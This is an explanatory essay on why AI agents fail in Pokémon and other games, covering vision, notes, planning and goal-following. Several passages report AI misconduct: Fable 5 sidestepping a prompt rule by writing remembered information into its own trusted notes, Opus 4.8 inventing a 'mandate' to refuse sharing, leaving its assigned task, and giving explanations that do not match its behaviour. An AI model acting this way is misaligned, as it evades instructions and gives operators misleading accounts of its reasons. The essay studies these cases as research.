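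| Problem | What goes wrong | What should fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing | The agent misses or misidentifies something on the screen | A text label on the object |
| Not remembering | It learned something useful earlier but has lost it | A correct note |
| Not forming a plan | It has the facts it needs but doesn't work out what to do | A list of steps |
| Not revising a plan | It sticks with an idea that the game has contradicted | A prompt to question the idea |

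The change that gets an agent unstuck is better evidence of why it was stuck than its behaviour is. If an agent gets unstuck as soon as the harness labels an object, it probably hadn't recognised the object before. Nobody has published such tests for the three places in Pokémon Red where the Claude models were stuck longest, but viewers' accounts and other agents' results give some clues.

### The Card Key in Silph Co.

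Silph Co. has eleven floors, and many of its doors open only with the Card Key, which lies on the ground and looks like a Poké Ball. Claude Opus 4.5 went weeks without picking it up. A commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), an essay by a regular viewer of the livestream, says the model had decided that what it needed wasn't an item on the ground, so it ignored items even when it walked right next to them. Poor vision doesn't fully explain the failure, because the harness put a small text label on people and items.

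Each failed search should have made that assumption less plausible. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the key isn't on the ground, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the key if the agent is right and no chance if it is wrong. After five failed searches, the probability that the key is on the ground rises from 20% to 89%. Opus 4.5 kept rechecking the same floors, so its main problem seems to have been failing to revise its plan. The size of the building also made it hard for the model to keep track of where it had been.

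A bad plan can also affect what a model notices. At the fourth gym, Opus 4.5 spent about four days circling the building looking for an open path. A tree it could have cut down was in plain view, but it tried to cut through the roof. It then left, and when it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. The model and the graphics were the same on both visits, which suggests that the difference was in what it was looking for. The essay suggests that the model's attention mechanisms screen out whatever seems irrelevant to its current goal, which is plausible but untested.

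Opus 4.7 got stuck in Silph Co. for a different reason, a failure of recognition. It had the Card Key but mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out how to use the key. It eventually gave up, did something else and solved the problem when it came back.

### The switches of the Cinnabar Mansion

In the Cinnabar Mansion, pressing a switch opens some barriers and closes others. The player has to work out this rule and keep track of the current setting. Opus 4.5 never worked out that the switches controlled the barriers, and recorded many wrong conclusions.

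In a maze where switches control the barriers, a useful note has to include the switch's state. For example, a switch might open barrier A and close barrier B, and pressing it again might reverse both. If an agent writes "A is open, B is closed", the note is correct only until the next press. When the agent then finds A closed, it may think the note was a mistake and change it, but the new version will also become false when the switch is pressed again. The note "A is open when the switch is on" would remain correct after each press.

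Opus 4.5 did much better in the Safari Zone, where the layout doesn't change. It searched systematically, took notes and got through fairly quickly. It left behind an item it needed to obtain the move Strength, but when it had to go back much later, it used its notes to find the way without trouble. Poor vision is a less likely explanation for its problems in the mansion, because Hershey's harness marks walkable tiles, so a closed barrier should have appeared as a blocked tile. The model most likely misunderstood how the puzzle worked, and the misunderstanding then stayed in its notes.

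### Was Victory Road a failure of vision?

In Victory Road, the player opens the way by pushing boulders onto floor switches. Markings for walkable tiles don't help identify the switches, because the character can walk over them like ordinary floor.

People who followed the runs disagree about why this stopped Claude. One view is that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possibilities, and it started to doubt that there was a switch. Opus 4.7, which has better vision, could see the switches and got through.

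Another viewer thinks that Opus 4.6 could see that the tile was different but took it for an item or a floor decoration and ignored it. Sometimes the model suggested that the tile might be a switch, or that it should find the switch before moving the boulder, but then it turned to a ladder or something else. A child playing in the 1990s wouldn't have known what a switch looked like either, but the one walkable tile that looks different from the rest is an obvious place to try pushing a boulder. The viewer mainly blames the model's strategy, and to a lesser extent its poor memory for what items look like.

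The disagreement is partly about what counts as seeing. If the second viewer is right, Opus 4.6 could tell the tiles apart but couldn't reliably recognise one of them as a switch. Opus 4.7's success doesn't resolve this, because vision wasn't the only thing that changed. Opus 4.7 was also quicker to try new tactics, and its harness let it store screenshots.

Other evidence suggests that strategy was at least part of the problem. In one puzzle, Opus 4.7 had notes and screenshots showing a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose harness described the cave in text, also had trouble. According to *Gemini 2.5*, it solved two of the four boulder puzzles unaided but made slow progress on the other two.

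Zhang then added the boulder-puzzle agent, whose prompt explained how boulders move and how to check a solution. It solved some of the complex puzzles on its first attempt. Since the agent used the same model, the improvement probably came from stating the problem clearly and working on it separately. Either better recognition or a better strategy might have been enough to get Opus 4.6 through Victory Road.

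### How notes help and harm

Anthropic compared the notes that two Claude models had written after 14,000 steps of Pokémon:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 31 | 10, organised into directories |
| Progress | Still in the second town | Three badges |
| Typical content | What characters in the game had said | Tactics and lessons from failures |
| Example | Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars | Defeat Bellsprout before it can use Sleep Powder |

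Two of Sonnet's files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had a file of lessons from its mistakes. In one entry, it noted that a maze of spinning tiles leads to different places depending on where you enter. In another, it recorded that a wall was solid for 20 tiles, so it didn't need to test the wall again.

This comparison doesn't prove that better notes led to faster progress, because a stronger player also has more worth writing down. In a fairer test outside games, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a web-search task with and without a memory folder, and the folder raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%. Memory also helps some models more than others. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8.

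Wrong notes can be worse than none. An earlier Claude model looking for the way onto a ship noted that it should press up, because it had read an instruction to walk "up the gangplank", but the entrance was below it. *Research Notes* describes a similar problem with OpenAI's o3, which misjudged the position of the Poké Balls in Professor Oak's laboratory by about two tiles. The error persisted for hundreds of actions, even though the screen showed nothing there. In another case, o3 spent 800 actions and about $100 treating something else as a Pokémon Center.

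o3 was better than Claude 3.7 at recalling what was in its context. This made its mistakes last longer, while Claude 3.7 more often detected nonsense in its earlier statements. Better recall can therefore make an agent perform worse if it doesn't also check what it recalls. *Beyond Memory* (2026) calls this problem "belief trapping" and reports that having an agent state its beliefs isn't enough to fix it. Its proposed system also checks the beliefs for consistency and repairs them. This improved results on four benchmarks with three models, but used more tokens.

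Agents can also lose good notes. In the worst example, Opus 4.6 deleted its description of the Victory Road switches during a clean-up. *Research Notes* suggests that such mistakes happen because models are poor at judging how long a task took, so they don't give priority to recording the solutions to difficult puzzles. A harness could help by storing the number of steps each discovery took, so that the model could distinguish a discovery that took five steps from one that took 5,000.

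The best evidence that notes directly affect performance comes from a different environment. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island. For 30 hours, each agent could climb, stack blocks and throw things, with no assigned task. Their context was reset every hour, so they could carry knowledge forward only through their files.

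The researchers then gave the agents four tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower within a time limit, and edited some of the agents' files. Removing the description of a technique hurt performance on the task that required that technique, while removing a false belief improved performance. Poor vision can't explain these results, because the agents received only text.

Agents on the island sometimes corrected their false beliefs. One had recorded that a certain rock couldn't be placed, but it later tried from higher up and succeeded. It then discovered that the rock produced extra blocks when it hit hard. Had the agent trusted its note, it might have missed one of the island's most useful features. Unlike Opus 4.6 in Victory Road, these agents rarely deleted anything, so their files kept growing. This preserves useful notes, but also false ones unless the agent corrects them.

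### PokéAgent's failure types

During the PokéAgent competition in 2025, Karten and colleagues saw different model families fail in different ways:

- **Claude models** had "memory corruption cascades", in which false information entered the context and led them in the wrong direction for a long time.
- **GPT models** committed too strongly to their plans and could persist with a poor strategy for hours or days.
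- **Qwen models** suffered from "computational paralysis" in battles. They calculated damage again and again, and even rechecked whether water beats fire, while their time ran out.
- **Gemini models** went back and forth between conflicting goals.

Of the four problems, Claude's failures involved remembering and revising, while GPT's mainly involved revising. Qwen's paralysis doesn't fit the table very well, because the model had the facts and considered sensible options but couldn't stop checking them and choose one.

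Karten and colleagues discovered the paralysis by showing models' written reasoning in a panel next to a live battle. Gemma-3-12B briefly explained why it would strengthen its Pokémon's attack, then did so. Qwen-3-14B filled the panel with calculations. From Qwen's results alone, the researchers could have concluded only that it played badly.

Karten and colleagues give no rates for these failures, so their descriptions are useful but don't show how common each one was. The division by model family is also doubtful. In *Research Notes*, OpenAI's o3 relied the most on its own false statements, while Claude 3.7 was better at dropping them. Both sources describe models from 2025 in particular harnesses, so neither is a good guide to what every Claude or GPT model will do.

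### "Panic" in Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Gemini 2.5* describes another failure. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's Pokémon were low on health or had few uses of their moves left, the model repeatedly wrote that it had to heal them or escape immediately. During these episodes its reasoning became noticeably worse, and it sometimes didn't use its pathfinding tool at all. The paper calls this "panic", but the word describes a pattern in the model's writing and play and isn't evidence that the model felt anything.

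Karten and colleagues use the same word for weaker models making one mistake after another in battle following a first error. In both cases, a setback makes the next decisions worse.

On one occasion, Gemini 2.5 Pro did revise a failing plan without outside help. It got stuck on a sloping road, on a tile it could leave only by pressing buttons faster than its harness allowed. It tried walking, an Escape Rope and the move Dig without success. After four hours, it switched to Fly, which carries the player to a town they have visited before. No walkthrough could have covered this trap, because it existed only in that harness. The model may have found this solution partly because it had run out of alternatives.

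### Which of these failures have faded?

Newer models do better on several of these problems. Opus 4.7 can see the Victory Road switches, and Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots. Viewers report that Opus 4.7 is less likely than Opus 4.5 to imagine seeing what it is looking for, and quicker to notice when it is repeating itself.

There is also some evidence that newer models can avoid panicking. When one of Fable 5's Pokémon was running low on moves in Hu's FireRed run, the model wrote a sensible plan to avoid battles and tall grass until it reached the next Pokémon Center. After Opus 4.7 narrowly lost to the champion, it bought healing items and used them in the rematch. These are single examples, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble under similar pressure.

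Anthropic reports a related improvement in an agent for long tasks other than games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers had added context resets to prevent this, but Opus 4.5 did not have the problem, so the resets became unnecessary.

Models still seem to have trouble remembering places. Fable 5 lost track of the Pokémon Center in Team Rocket Edition and retested walls in FireRed that it should have remembered. It is less clear whether computational paralysis and excessive commitment to plans have faded, because successful adventure runs by other models don't test Qwen in battles or show how often GPT models stick with a bad strategy.

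### Revising a plan that already works

Unlike an agent that is stuck, an agent whose plan works but is much slower than necessary has no sign that something is wrong. The offline part of *SpeedrunBench* tests this in a level of SuperTux, where agents have 200 turns to improve a complete list of inputs. After each turn, the agent learns how many frames its list took to reach the goal or, if it failed, how far it got. It doesn't need to see any pictures, so the test largely removes vision as a cause of failure.

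Some runs started from nothing. Others started from a working route of 9,498 frames, which GPT-5.6 Sol had produced while playing live. In a further experiment, agents started from the same slow route but could test up to 200 versions privately on each turn. These are the frames each model needed in its best version:

| Model | From scratch | From the slow route | From the slow route, with private tests |
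|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never reached the goal | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Without private tests, every run that started from the slow route stayed within 12% of it. Five of the six models were 3.8 to 4.9 times faster when they started from scratch. The sixth, GLM 5.2, could finish the level only when it had a route to work from.

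The effect was smaller in Super Mario Land, where the starting route came from a person and took 6,017 frames. Four models that completed the level both with that route and from scratch were 1.3 to 1.9 times faster from scratch. The SuperTux route was much further from the best possible time, so models could gain more by abandoning it.

Small edits don't get an agent very far because changing the beginning of the list can break everything after it. If the character reaches a gap earlier than before, a jump listed for frame 500 may now come too late. Removing a short pause near the end is fairly safe, but an agent that makes only safe changes will keep the slow route and finish it only slightly faster.

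A lack of tests can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that started from scratch also had only one test per turn. The others could have ignored the slow route and done the same, but the software may have discouraged this, since each turn is built around choosing the best route so far and proposing an edit to it. Some of their apparent reluctance to start over may have come from following what they took to be the instructions. Telling them that they could discard the route would help show how much this mattered.

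With private tests, all four models in that experiment abandoned the slow route, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record. So these models can replace a poor plan, but they seem to need an easy way to test the new one.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) offers similar evidence from predictable, fully described environments, where agents don't have to cope with chance or hidden information. Agents that chose one step at a time made short-sighted decisions early and rarely recovered. Keeping several promising paths open didn't help much if the agent still judged them step by step. Agents did better when they looked ahead and evaluated where whole sequences of actions would lead. Even perfect vision and reliable notes might therefore not be enough for good planning.

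Pokémon harnesses rarely offer this kind of lookahead. An emulator could save the game, let the agent try a series of boulder pushes and then restore the save, but Hu left out these retries to measure the model's competence rather than the engineer's. Without retries, an agent has to predict the result of each push or accept the consequences of a mistake. This makes Victory Road a harder test of planning than the version of SuperTux with private tests.

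### What would a controlled test vary?

Anecdotes from watched runs are good evidence that a failure can happen. One log containing a false note followed by hours of play based on it is enough to establish that the model can make this mistake. Anecdotes are much weaker evidence of how often a failure happens or why. People remember a month in the mansion better than uneventful play, and viewers usually have only one run of each model to compare. Their impressions can also be hard to reconcile. One viewer found Opus 4.7 better than Opus 4.5 at noticing failure and trying something else, but a bit more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

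An agent's written reasoning is a useful but incomplete record. Hu's logs contain summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, and Hu warns that these don't directly show what happens inside the model. A model might register a switch without mentioning it.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) offers a way to check with linear probes, which are simple programs that learn to predict a hidden fact about the game from a model's internal activity. The observation-belief gap is the difference between the true fact and what the probe can recover. If a probe could reliably detect the switch while the model was calling it decoration, the failure would lie in how the model used the information. Probes require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers could use them only on open models.

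A simpler experiment would save the game just before a difficult boulder puzzle and compare five versions of the harness:

- **Baseline:** the usual screenshots, notes and instructions.
- **Label:** the same, plus text identifying the switch.
- **Note:** the same as the baseline, plus a correct description of what switches look like.
- **Plan:** the same as the baseline, plus the order in which to move the boulders.
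- **Doubt:** the same as the baseline, plus a regular prompt to list current assumptions and test one of them.

Ten one-hour runs of each version would be enough to detect a large effect, and would cost about $450 at the roughly $9 an hour that Gemini Pro cost in the minimal harness. If the label raised successes from one in ten to nine in ten, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.001). A rise from three to seven would be inconclusive (*p* ≈ 0.18).

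The four aids may also work better together. For example, a description of the switch might help only if the agent also rechecks its assumption that the tile is decoration. Testing every combination would take 160 runs across 16 versions and cost about $1,440.

Researchers could use the same saved game to test how agents manage their notes. They could add one true note, describing the switch, and one false note, such as a claim that the boulder can't move left. They would then measure how long the false note remains after the agent sees evidence against it, and whether the true note is still there after the next few clean-ups. Both measurements matter because an agent could remove the false note quickly by deleting everything.

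## Do agents pursue the goal they are given?

An agent with accurate notes and a workable plan can still spend its time on something other than the task in its prompt. Goal-following means acting towards the assigned objective, whether or not the agent is able to achieve it. A badge count mixes the two:

P(badge) = P(agent tries) × P(success if it tries)

An agent that wins a badge in 30% of its runs may try in every run and usually fail, or try in only 30% of runs and succeed every time.

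Agents can also go off course for different reasons. In this invented example, four agents are told to win badges, and each has one badge after 5,000 steps.

| Agent | Highest level | Tiles visited | Species owned | Objective in its notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 900 | 4 | Find the way out of Mt. Moon |
| B | 14 | 1,600 | 5 | Talk to everyone in Pewter City |
| C | 38 | 500 | 4 | Reach level 40, then enter Mt. Moon |
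| D | 19 | 1,300 | 15 | Fill the Pokédex; badges can wait |

Agent A is pursuing the goal but can't get through the cave. Agent B lost the goal when a summary left it out. Agent C still has the goal but chose a poor subgoal, since Mt. Moon doesn't require a level-40 team. Agent D knows its instruction and is disregarding it. The other columns help to distinguish these cases but don't settle all of them. If D believed that a large collection would help at the next gym, its problem would be the same as C's. To check, an evaluator could tell D that its team is already strong enough and see whether it keeps catching Pokémon.

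Inability is the easiest of these explanations to check. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that measures how strongly an agent pursues a goal relative to its capabilities. In Pokémon, an evaluator could start the agent from a save at the door of Misty's gym and tell it to beat her. If it wins eight times out of ten from there but rarely visits the gym in a long run, the difficulty of the battle isn't stopping it.

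When agents fail short tasks, it is probably mostly because they are unable to do them. Ashok and colleagues used Claude Code to label why Gemini 3.6 Flash failed their tasks, and checked some of the labels by hand. Gemini mostly had trouble seeing exactly where things were, lining up with them and pressing buttons at the right moment. The limit of 75 presses left it little time to lose track of the task. But some failures came from poor coordination between the part of the agent that set subgoals and the part that pressed buttons.

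### Opus 4.7's detours

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to leave dungeons unfinished and come back later. This helped in Silph Co., where it didn't work out how to use the Card Key until it returned.

The habit wasted time in Rock Tunnel. Opus 4.7 went to fetch Flash, a move that people need to see the path there, but it couldn't help because the model's harness already marked the walkable tiles. A viewer who followed the run adds that the model went back and forth between puzzles it could have solved one at a time, and had to repeat the walk with every switch.

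These detours were subgoals, some chosen well and some badly. Opus 4.7 kept the main goal throughout, since it returned to the dungeons and finished the game. An evaluator who measured commitment by time spent at the current obstacle would rank Opus 4.7 below Opus 4.5, which stayed in Silph Co. for weeks.

Whether leaving makes sense depends on how likely it is that the agent needs something from elsewhere. Suppose that chance is 20% at first, and that otherwise each attempt at the dungeon has a 10% chance of success. After *n* failures, the probability that something is missing is

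0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^*n*)

This is 22% after one failure, 30% after five and 67% after 20. An agent that leaves after one failure will usually waste the trip, but one still trying after 50 is almost certainly missing something. The number of switches therefore isn't a good measure of goal-following. It would be more useful to record why the agent left, how many steps the detour took and whether it came back with anything it then used.

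### Conflicting and impossible goals

Goal oscillation, which Karten and colleagues saw in Gemini models, is a different problem, in which the agent keeps switching goals before it achieves any of them. For example, an agent near the end of a cave with a weak team might turn back to heal, decide halfway that the exit is closer, then meet a wild Pokémon and turn back again. It never gets out of the cave, even though each decision is defensible on its own.

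The harness may have contributed, since advice from PokéAgent's helpers could conflict with its central agent's route plan. A log of the agent's stated objective would help evaluators count how often it reverses course without new information. For example, switching from healing to reaching the exit, back to healing, and then to the exit again would count as three reversals if the agent learned nothing new in between.

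An agent can also faithfully pursue an impossible goal. Gemini did this when it searched for tea that exists only in the remakes and again when it tried to fly to the power plant in Yellow Legacy. Both times it was trying to make progress, but a false belief had led it to adopt a subgoal that it could not achieve however well it played.

Such a subgoal can last a long time once it is in the notes, because the game never displays a message that there is no tea. Persistence, usually a strength, makes the search longer. Storing the source of each subgoal and a condition for dropping it might help. The note "Find tea (remembered, not seen in this game); stop after searching the department store" would be much less harmful than "Find tea".

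### Did Fable 5 disregard its instructions?

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu's prompt told Fable 5 to trust only the current screenshot and its own notes, not its memory of Pokémon. Fable 5 still planned to collect Oak's Parcel long before anyone in the game had mentioned it. Hu argues that this wasn't disobedience, although it looks like a clear case of ignoring an instruction.

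Hu argues that no model could follow the rule completely, because even recognising a dialogue box or a health bar relies on prior knowledge that the model can't switch off. Hu also argues that Fable 5 treated its memory as a prediction to be checked. It wrote that the rival would choose Charmander, but moved on only after the next screenshot confirmed it.

The first argument is convincing for recognition but less so for planning. Fable 5 may have been unable to avoid thinking of the parcel, but it could have left the parcel out of its plan. The second argument has some support in the prompt's rule that the screen is right whenever it conflicts with the model's memory, which suggests that tentative guesses are acceptable. However, the instruction to "trust only two sources" suggests the opposite.

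The rule also had a loophole. Fable 5's notes were one of the two trusted sources, and Fable 5 wrote them. Once it had put the parcel in its notes at turn 78, it could follow the plan on every later turn without breaking the rule, even though the information had come from memory. (The prompt did warn that the notes were only past guesses.)

Fable 5 departed from the purpose of the rule, but this is weak evidence that it would ignore an instruction it could easily follow. A clearer rule would be "Don't write down the name of any place, person or item until it has appeared on the screen." A program could check compliance by comparing the notes with the game's text. Running the model with and without the rule would show whether the rule had any effect.

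### Nine agents with a chat channel

Following one instruction can also take time and money away from another. In the Pokémon episode in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel and colleagues told nine agents, running three models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to beat Pokémon Red and play as far as they could. The same prompt told them to post their "tips, tricks, and troubles" to a shared channel, at most once per turn. Each agent played its own copy of the game, so none needed the others to make progress.

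Over about 36 hours, the agents took 33,089 turns and wrote 7,711 posts, or roughly one post every four turns. Most were general status updates, and 72% named no other agent. The researchers counted a message for each agent that a post named, which gave 3,055 messages:

| Agent | Posts | Messages sent | Messages received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 997 | 1,656 | 1,023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,670 | 655 | 509 |
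| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 252 | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 770 | 56 | 484 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 676 | 4 | 90 |
| Other four agents | 3,238 | 432 | 819 |

Opus 5 sent more than half of all the messages, while GPT-5.6 Sol received many and sent few. The agents didn't favour models from their own company. They sent those models 21.8% of their messages, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen recipients at random.

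This doesn't show that chatting distracted agents from the game, because posting was part of their instructions. Posting used tokens, which counted towards each agent's spending limit, but a useful tip could have saved time. Cassel and colleagues didn't analyse the content of the messages or run the same agents without the channel. They also gave the agents very different budgets, and describe the episode as a single observation, not an estimate. Repeating the episode with equal budgets, with and without the channel, would show whether the chat helped or hurt.

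Another experiment in the same paper gives much better evidence that an agent can set aside its assigned task for something else. Claude Opus 4.8 had about 12 minutes left to finish a coding task that would take roughly that long. It then saw a message from another agent working on a difficult proof, and could either reply or continue its own work. Opus 4.8 replied in 3 of 450 cases when the message expressed moderate frustration or less, and in 292 of 300 when the other agent sounded highly or extremely distressed. The task and deadline were the same, so a difference in ability can't explain the change.

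Inaction is harder to interpret. In a longer version of this experiment, Grok 4.3 never comforted a struggling agent, but it had fallen into a loop of posting status messages such as "idle", and 88% of its 37,119 messages were exact duplicates. The researchers therefore don't treat its failure to comfort the agent as a decision.

### Comparing behaviour with a model's internal map

Arghal and colleagues looked inside a model to try to tell whether an agent fails because it lacks ability or because it isn't pursuing its goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square on a grid with walls. They showed it the whole grid as text at every step, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. They did this because language models, including the most capable ones, did badly when part of the grid was hidden, which made the two explanations hard to distinguish.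 Pokémon has the same difficulty, since most of its map is hidden.

The study used 300 random grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, with ten attempts at each. An attempt was cut off once the model had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It did so 100% of the time on grids without inner walls and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's error rate therefore rose with the difficulty of the task, as expected of an agent that is trying but has limited ability.

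The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. However, it made few wrong moves and reached the goal 98.9% of the time.

Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%), but with about 100 attempts of each kind, this gap could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training data. Picking up an item that looks useless would be harder to call a mistake in Pokémon, because the item may be needed 10,000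 steps later.

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct it from the model's internal activity. The best general probe identified about 70% to 76% of cells correctly, depending on the size of the grid, and on average placed the agent and the goal less than two cells from their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. If the goal is three cells to the right but the map shows it two cells up, a step up is correct on the map even though it is a mistake on the real grid.

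On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. If the model was using that map, more than half of its mistakes were sensible attempts to reach the goal based on a wrong picture of its surroundings.

There are several reasons to be careful with that figure:

- The reconstructed map matched the model's moves less well than the real grid did (about 82% versus 87%).
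- Even a randomly altered map would make some mistakes look right, because on open ground two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.
- The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.
- Altering the internal activity changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it in all layers at once, so they haven't established that the model relies on the map their probe found.

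A wrong map probably explains some of the failures, but the true share could be well below 57.9%. The study also covers only one model on one simple task.

### Giving one agent different goals

Most Pokémon evaluations assign the goal that the game already encourages. Characters direct the player to the next gym, and walkthroughs describe the route to the champion. An agent that ignored its prompt and followed the game's familiar story would also win badges. Beating the game is therefore strong evidence that an agent can play well, but weaker evidence that it was pursuing the goal it was given.

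A better test would give the same agent goals that call for different behaviour. An evaluator could save Pokémon Red in Viridian City, after the delivery of Oak's parcel and with ten Poké Balls in the bag. The agent would start there with one of four instructions: win badges, catch as many species as possible, visit as many places as possible, or just "play the game". The model, harness, notes and budget would stay the same. The averages might look like these invented ones:

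| Instruction | Badges | Species owned | Tiles visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win badges | 1.4 | 5 | 1,900 |
| Catch species | 0.6 | 13 | 2,100 |
| Explore | 0.8 | 5 | 3,400 |
| Play the game | 1.4 | 6 | 2,000 |

This agent clearly responds to instructions. When the prompt asks it to catch more species or explore more, it does, and it wins fewer badges as a result. But it wins no more badges when told to win them than when told just to play, so its badge count alone would not be evidence that it follows instructions.

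If the four rows were all alike, the agent might be ignoring the goal or might be unable to pursue it. Short tasks like those of Ashok and colleagues, which include fishing for a Pokémon, could show whether the agent can catch anything at all. Their benchmark already gives agents many goals within one game, but it records only whether they complete each task, not how the goal changes the rest of their play.

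Nine runs, three for each of the first three instructions, could be enough to detect a clear effect. The instructions can be assigned to those runs in 9! ÷ (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 ways, so if the true assignment fits the results better than all the others, the *p*-value is about 0.0006. This would show that the instructions made some difference, but estimating how much would take more runs. Five six-hour runs of each of the four versions would cost about $1,080 at Gemini Pro's rate of roughly $9 an hour.

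An evaluator could test whether agents lose their goals by replacing "win badges" with "catch species" halfway through a run and counting the steps until the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent switches at first but returns to the gyms after a context compaction, its summary has probably dropped the new goal or kept the old one.

In an experiment outside games by Cassel and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 controlled all the computing capacity for testing software, while another agent had none. When the prompt made Opus 4.8 responsible for both agents' results, it shared at the highest rate the experiment could measure, but when the prompt said its aim was to clear its own service's backlog, it almost never shared. With a more neutral prompt, it sometimes supplied a goal itself. In one case it refused to share, citing a "mandate" to clear its own backlog that nobody had given it. Because an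 agent without an assigned goal may still behave as if it had one, it is useful to include "play the game" as a comparison.

### What can behaviour show about motives?

A changed-goal test can show that an instruction affects what an agent does, but not why the agent follows it. An agent walking to a gym may be acting on the prompt, continuing a story it knows from training or following an old note. The walk would look the same in each case, so an evaluator can distinguish these explanations only by changing the prompt, the map or the notes. Each change can rule out some explanations, but others will always remain. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a different goal could still behave as instructed while that was useful to it, so good behaviour in a game can't rule out such a goal.

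An agent's stated reasons are limited evidence of which goal it is pursuing. Cassel and colleagues ran a purchasing task in which Claude Opus 4.8 could share its budget with another agent. It shared in 51% of cases when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but in only 15% when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. When it did not share with agents labelled as another model, it usually explained that it was focusing on its own task. The task was the same under both labels, so this explanation does not account for the difference.

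Games are more useful for finding out what an agent will do when its instructions conflict with something else. If an agent told to catch species ignores an open gym for six hours, that is good evidence that, in that game and harness, the instruction outweighs the game's familiar story of beating gyms, whatever the reason. It would take a separate test to find out whether the instruction also outweighs a distressed message from another player.

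## Do the findings hold in other games?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Pokémon, which is unusual in several ways. An agent can't permanently lose, guides are easy to find, and the older versions take place on a flat grid where little happens until the player acts. A finding from Pokémon is more convincing if it also holds in a game that lacks one of these features. Slay the Spire ends when the character dies. Earthborne Rangers is obscure, and the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be new to every player. Pokémon Legends: Z-A and Portal take place in three dimensions.

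### Slay the Spire

In SpireClimb, Epoch AI's benchmark for this card game, the model has to click on the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting, where GPT-6 Astra now wins 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of runs and Astra wins 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%.

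Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) explain in *AlphaDefect* why the game is hard to plan for. Adding cards to the deck helps a player survive the next few fights but often hurts the run as a whole. The final bosses have so much health that the player needs a deck whose damage keeps growing during the fight, and that deck may look very different from one that does well early. When one trained agent played the sequel at its lowest difficulty, the third-act boss fight accounted for 7% of its decisions and 59% of its losses. This fight is a chokepoint much like the Cinnabar Mansion, except that the agent gets only one attempt per run.

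Language models seem to plan too little for the later fights in Slay the Spire. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on a study in which recent models played at the highest difficulty. They put safety first, then struggled in the second half of the run and died. We would expect this from an agent that judges each decision by its effect on the next few fights. Such an agent may still finish Pokémon, because it can train for another day and try again, but it loses in Slay the Spire.

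Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, so models have learned a lot about it. To check how much this matters, Epoch AI also had them play the sequel, which came out in March 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, and top players win about 95% there. Astra's win rate was about 37% of the top players' rate in the sequel and 20% in the original. If memorised strategy guides explained most of its success, we would expect Astra to do better relative to top players in the original. However, the sequel keeps many of the original's rules and characters, so a guide to the first game is still useful in the second.

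Luck can't explain most of the models' losses. 8e9f's engine, Amber Eye, won 90 of 100 games with one character at the original game's hardest setting, which shows that nearly all starting positions are winnable. 8e9f trained it for about a month on a desktop computer, over 13.8 million games. In the sequel, AlphaDefect wins 62% to 77% of runs at the hardest setting, depending on the character, without searching ahead. Players of all levels won 11% to 20% of the runs they uploaded. Astra's 35% comes from an earlier version of the game, so the gap to AlphaDefect is approximate.

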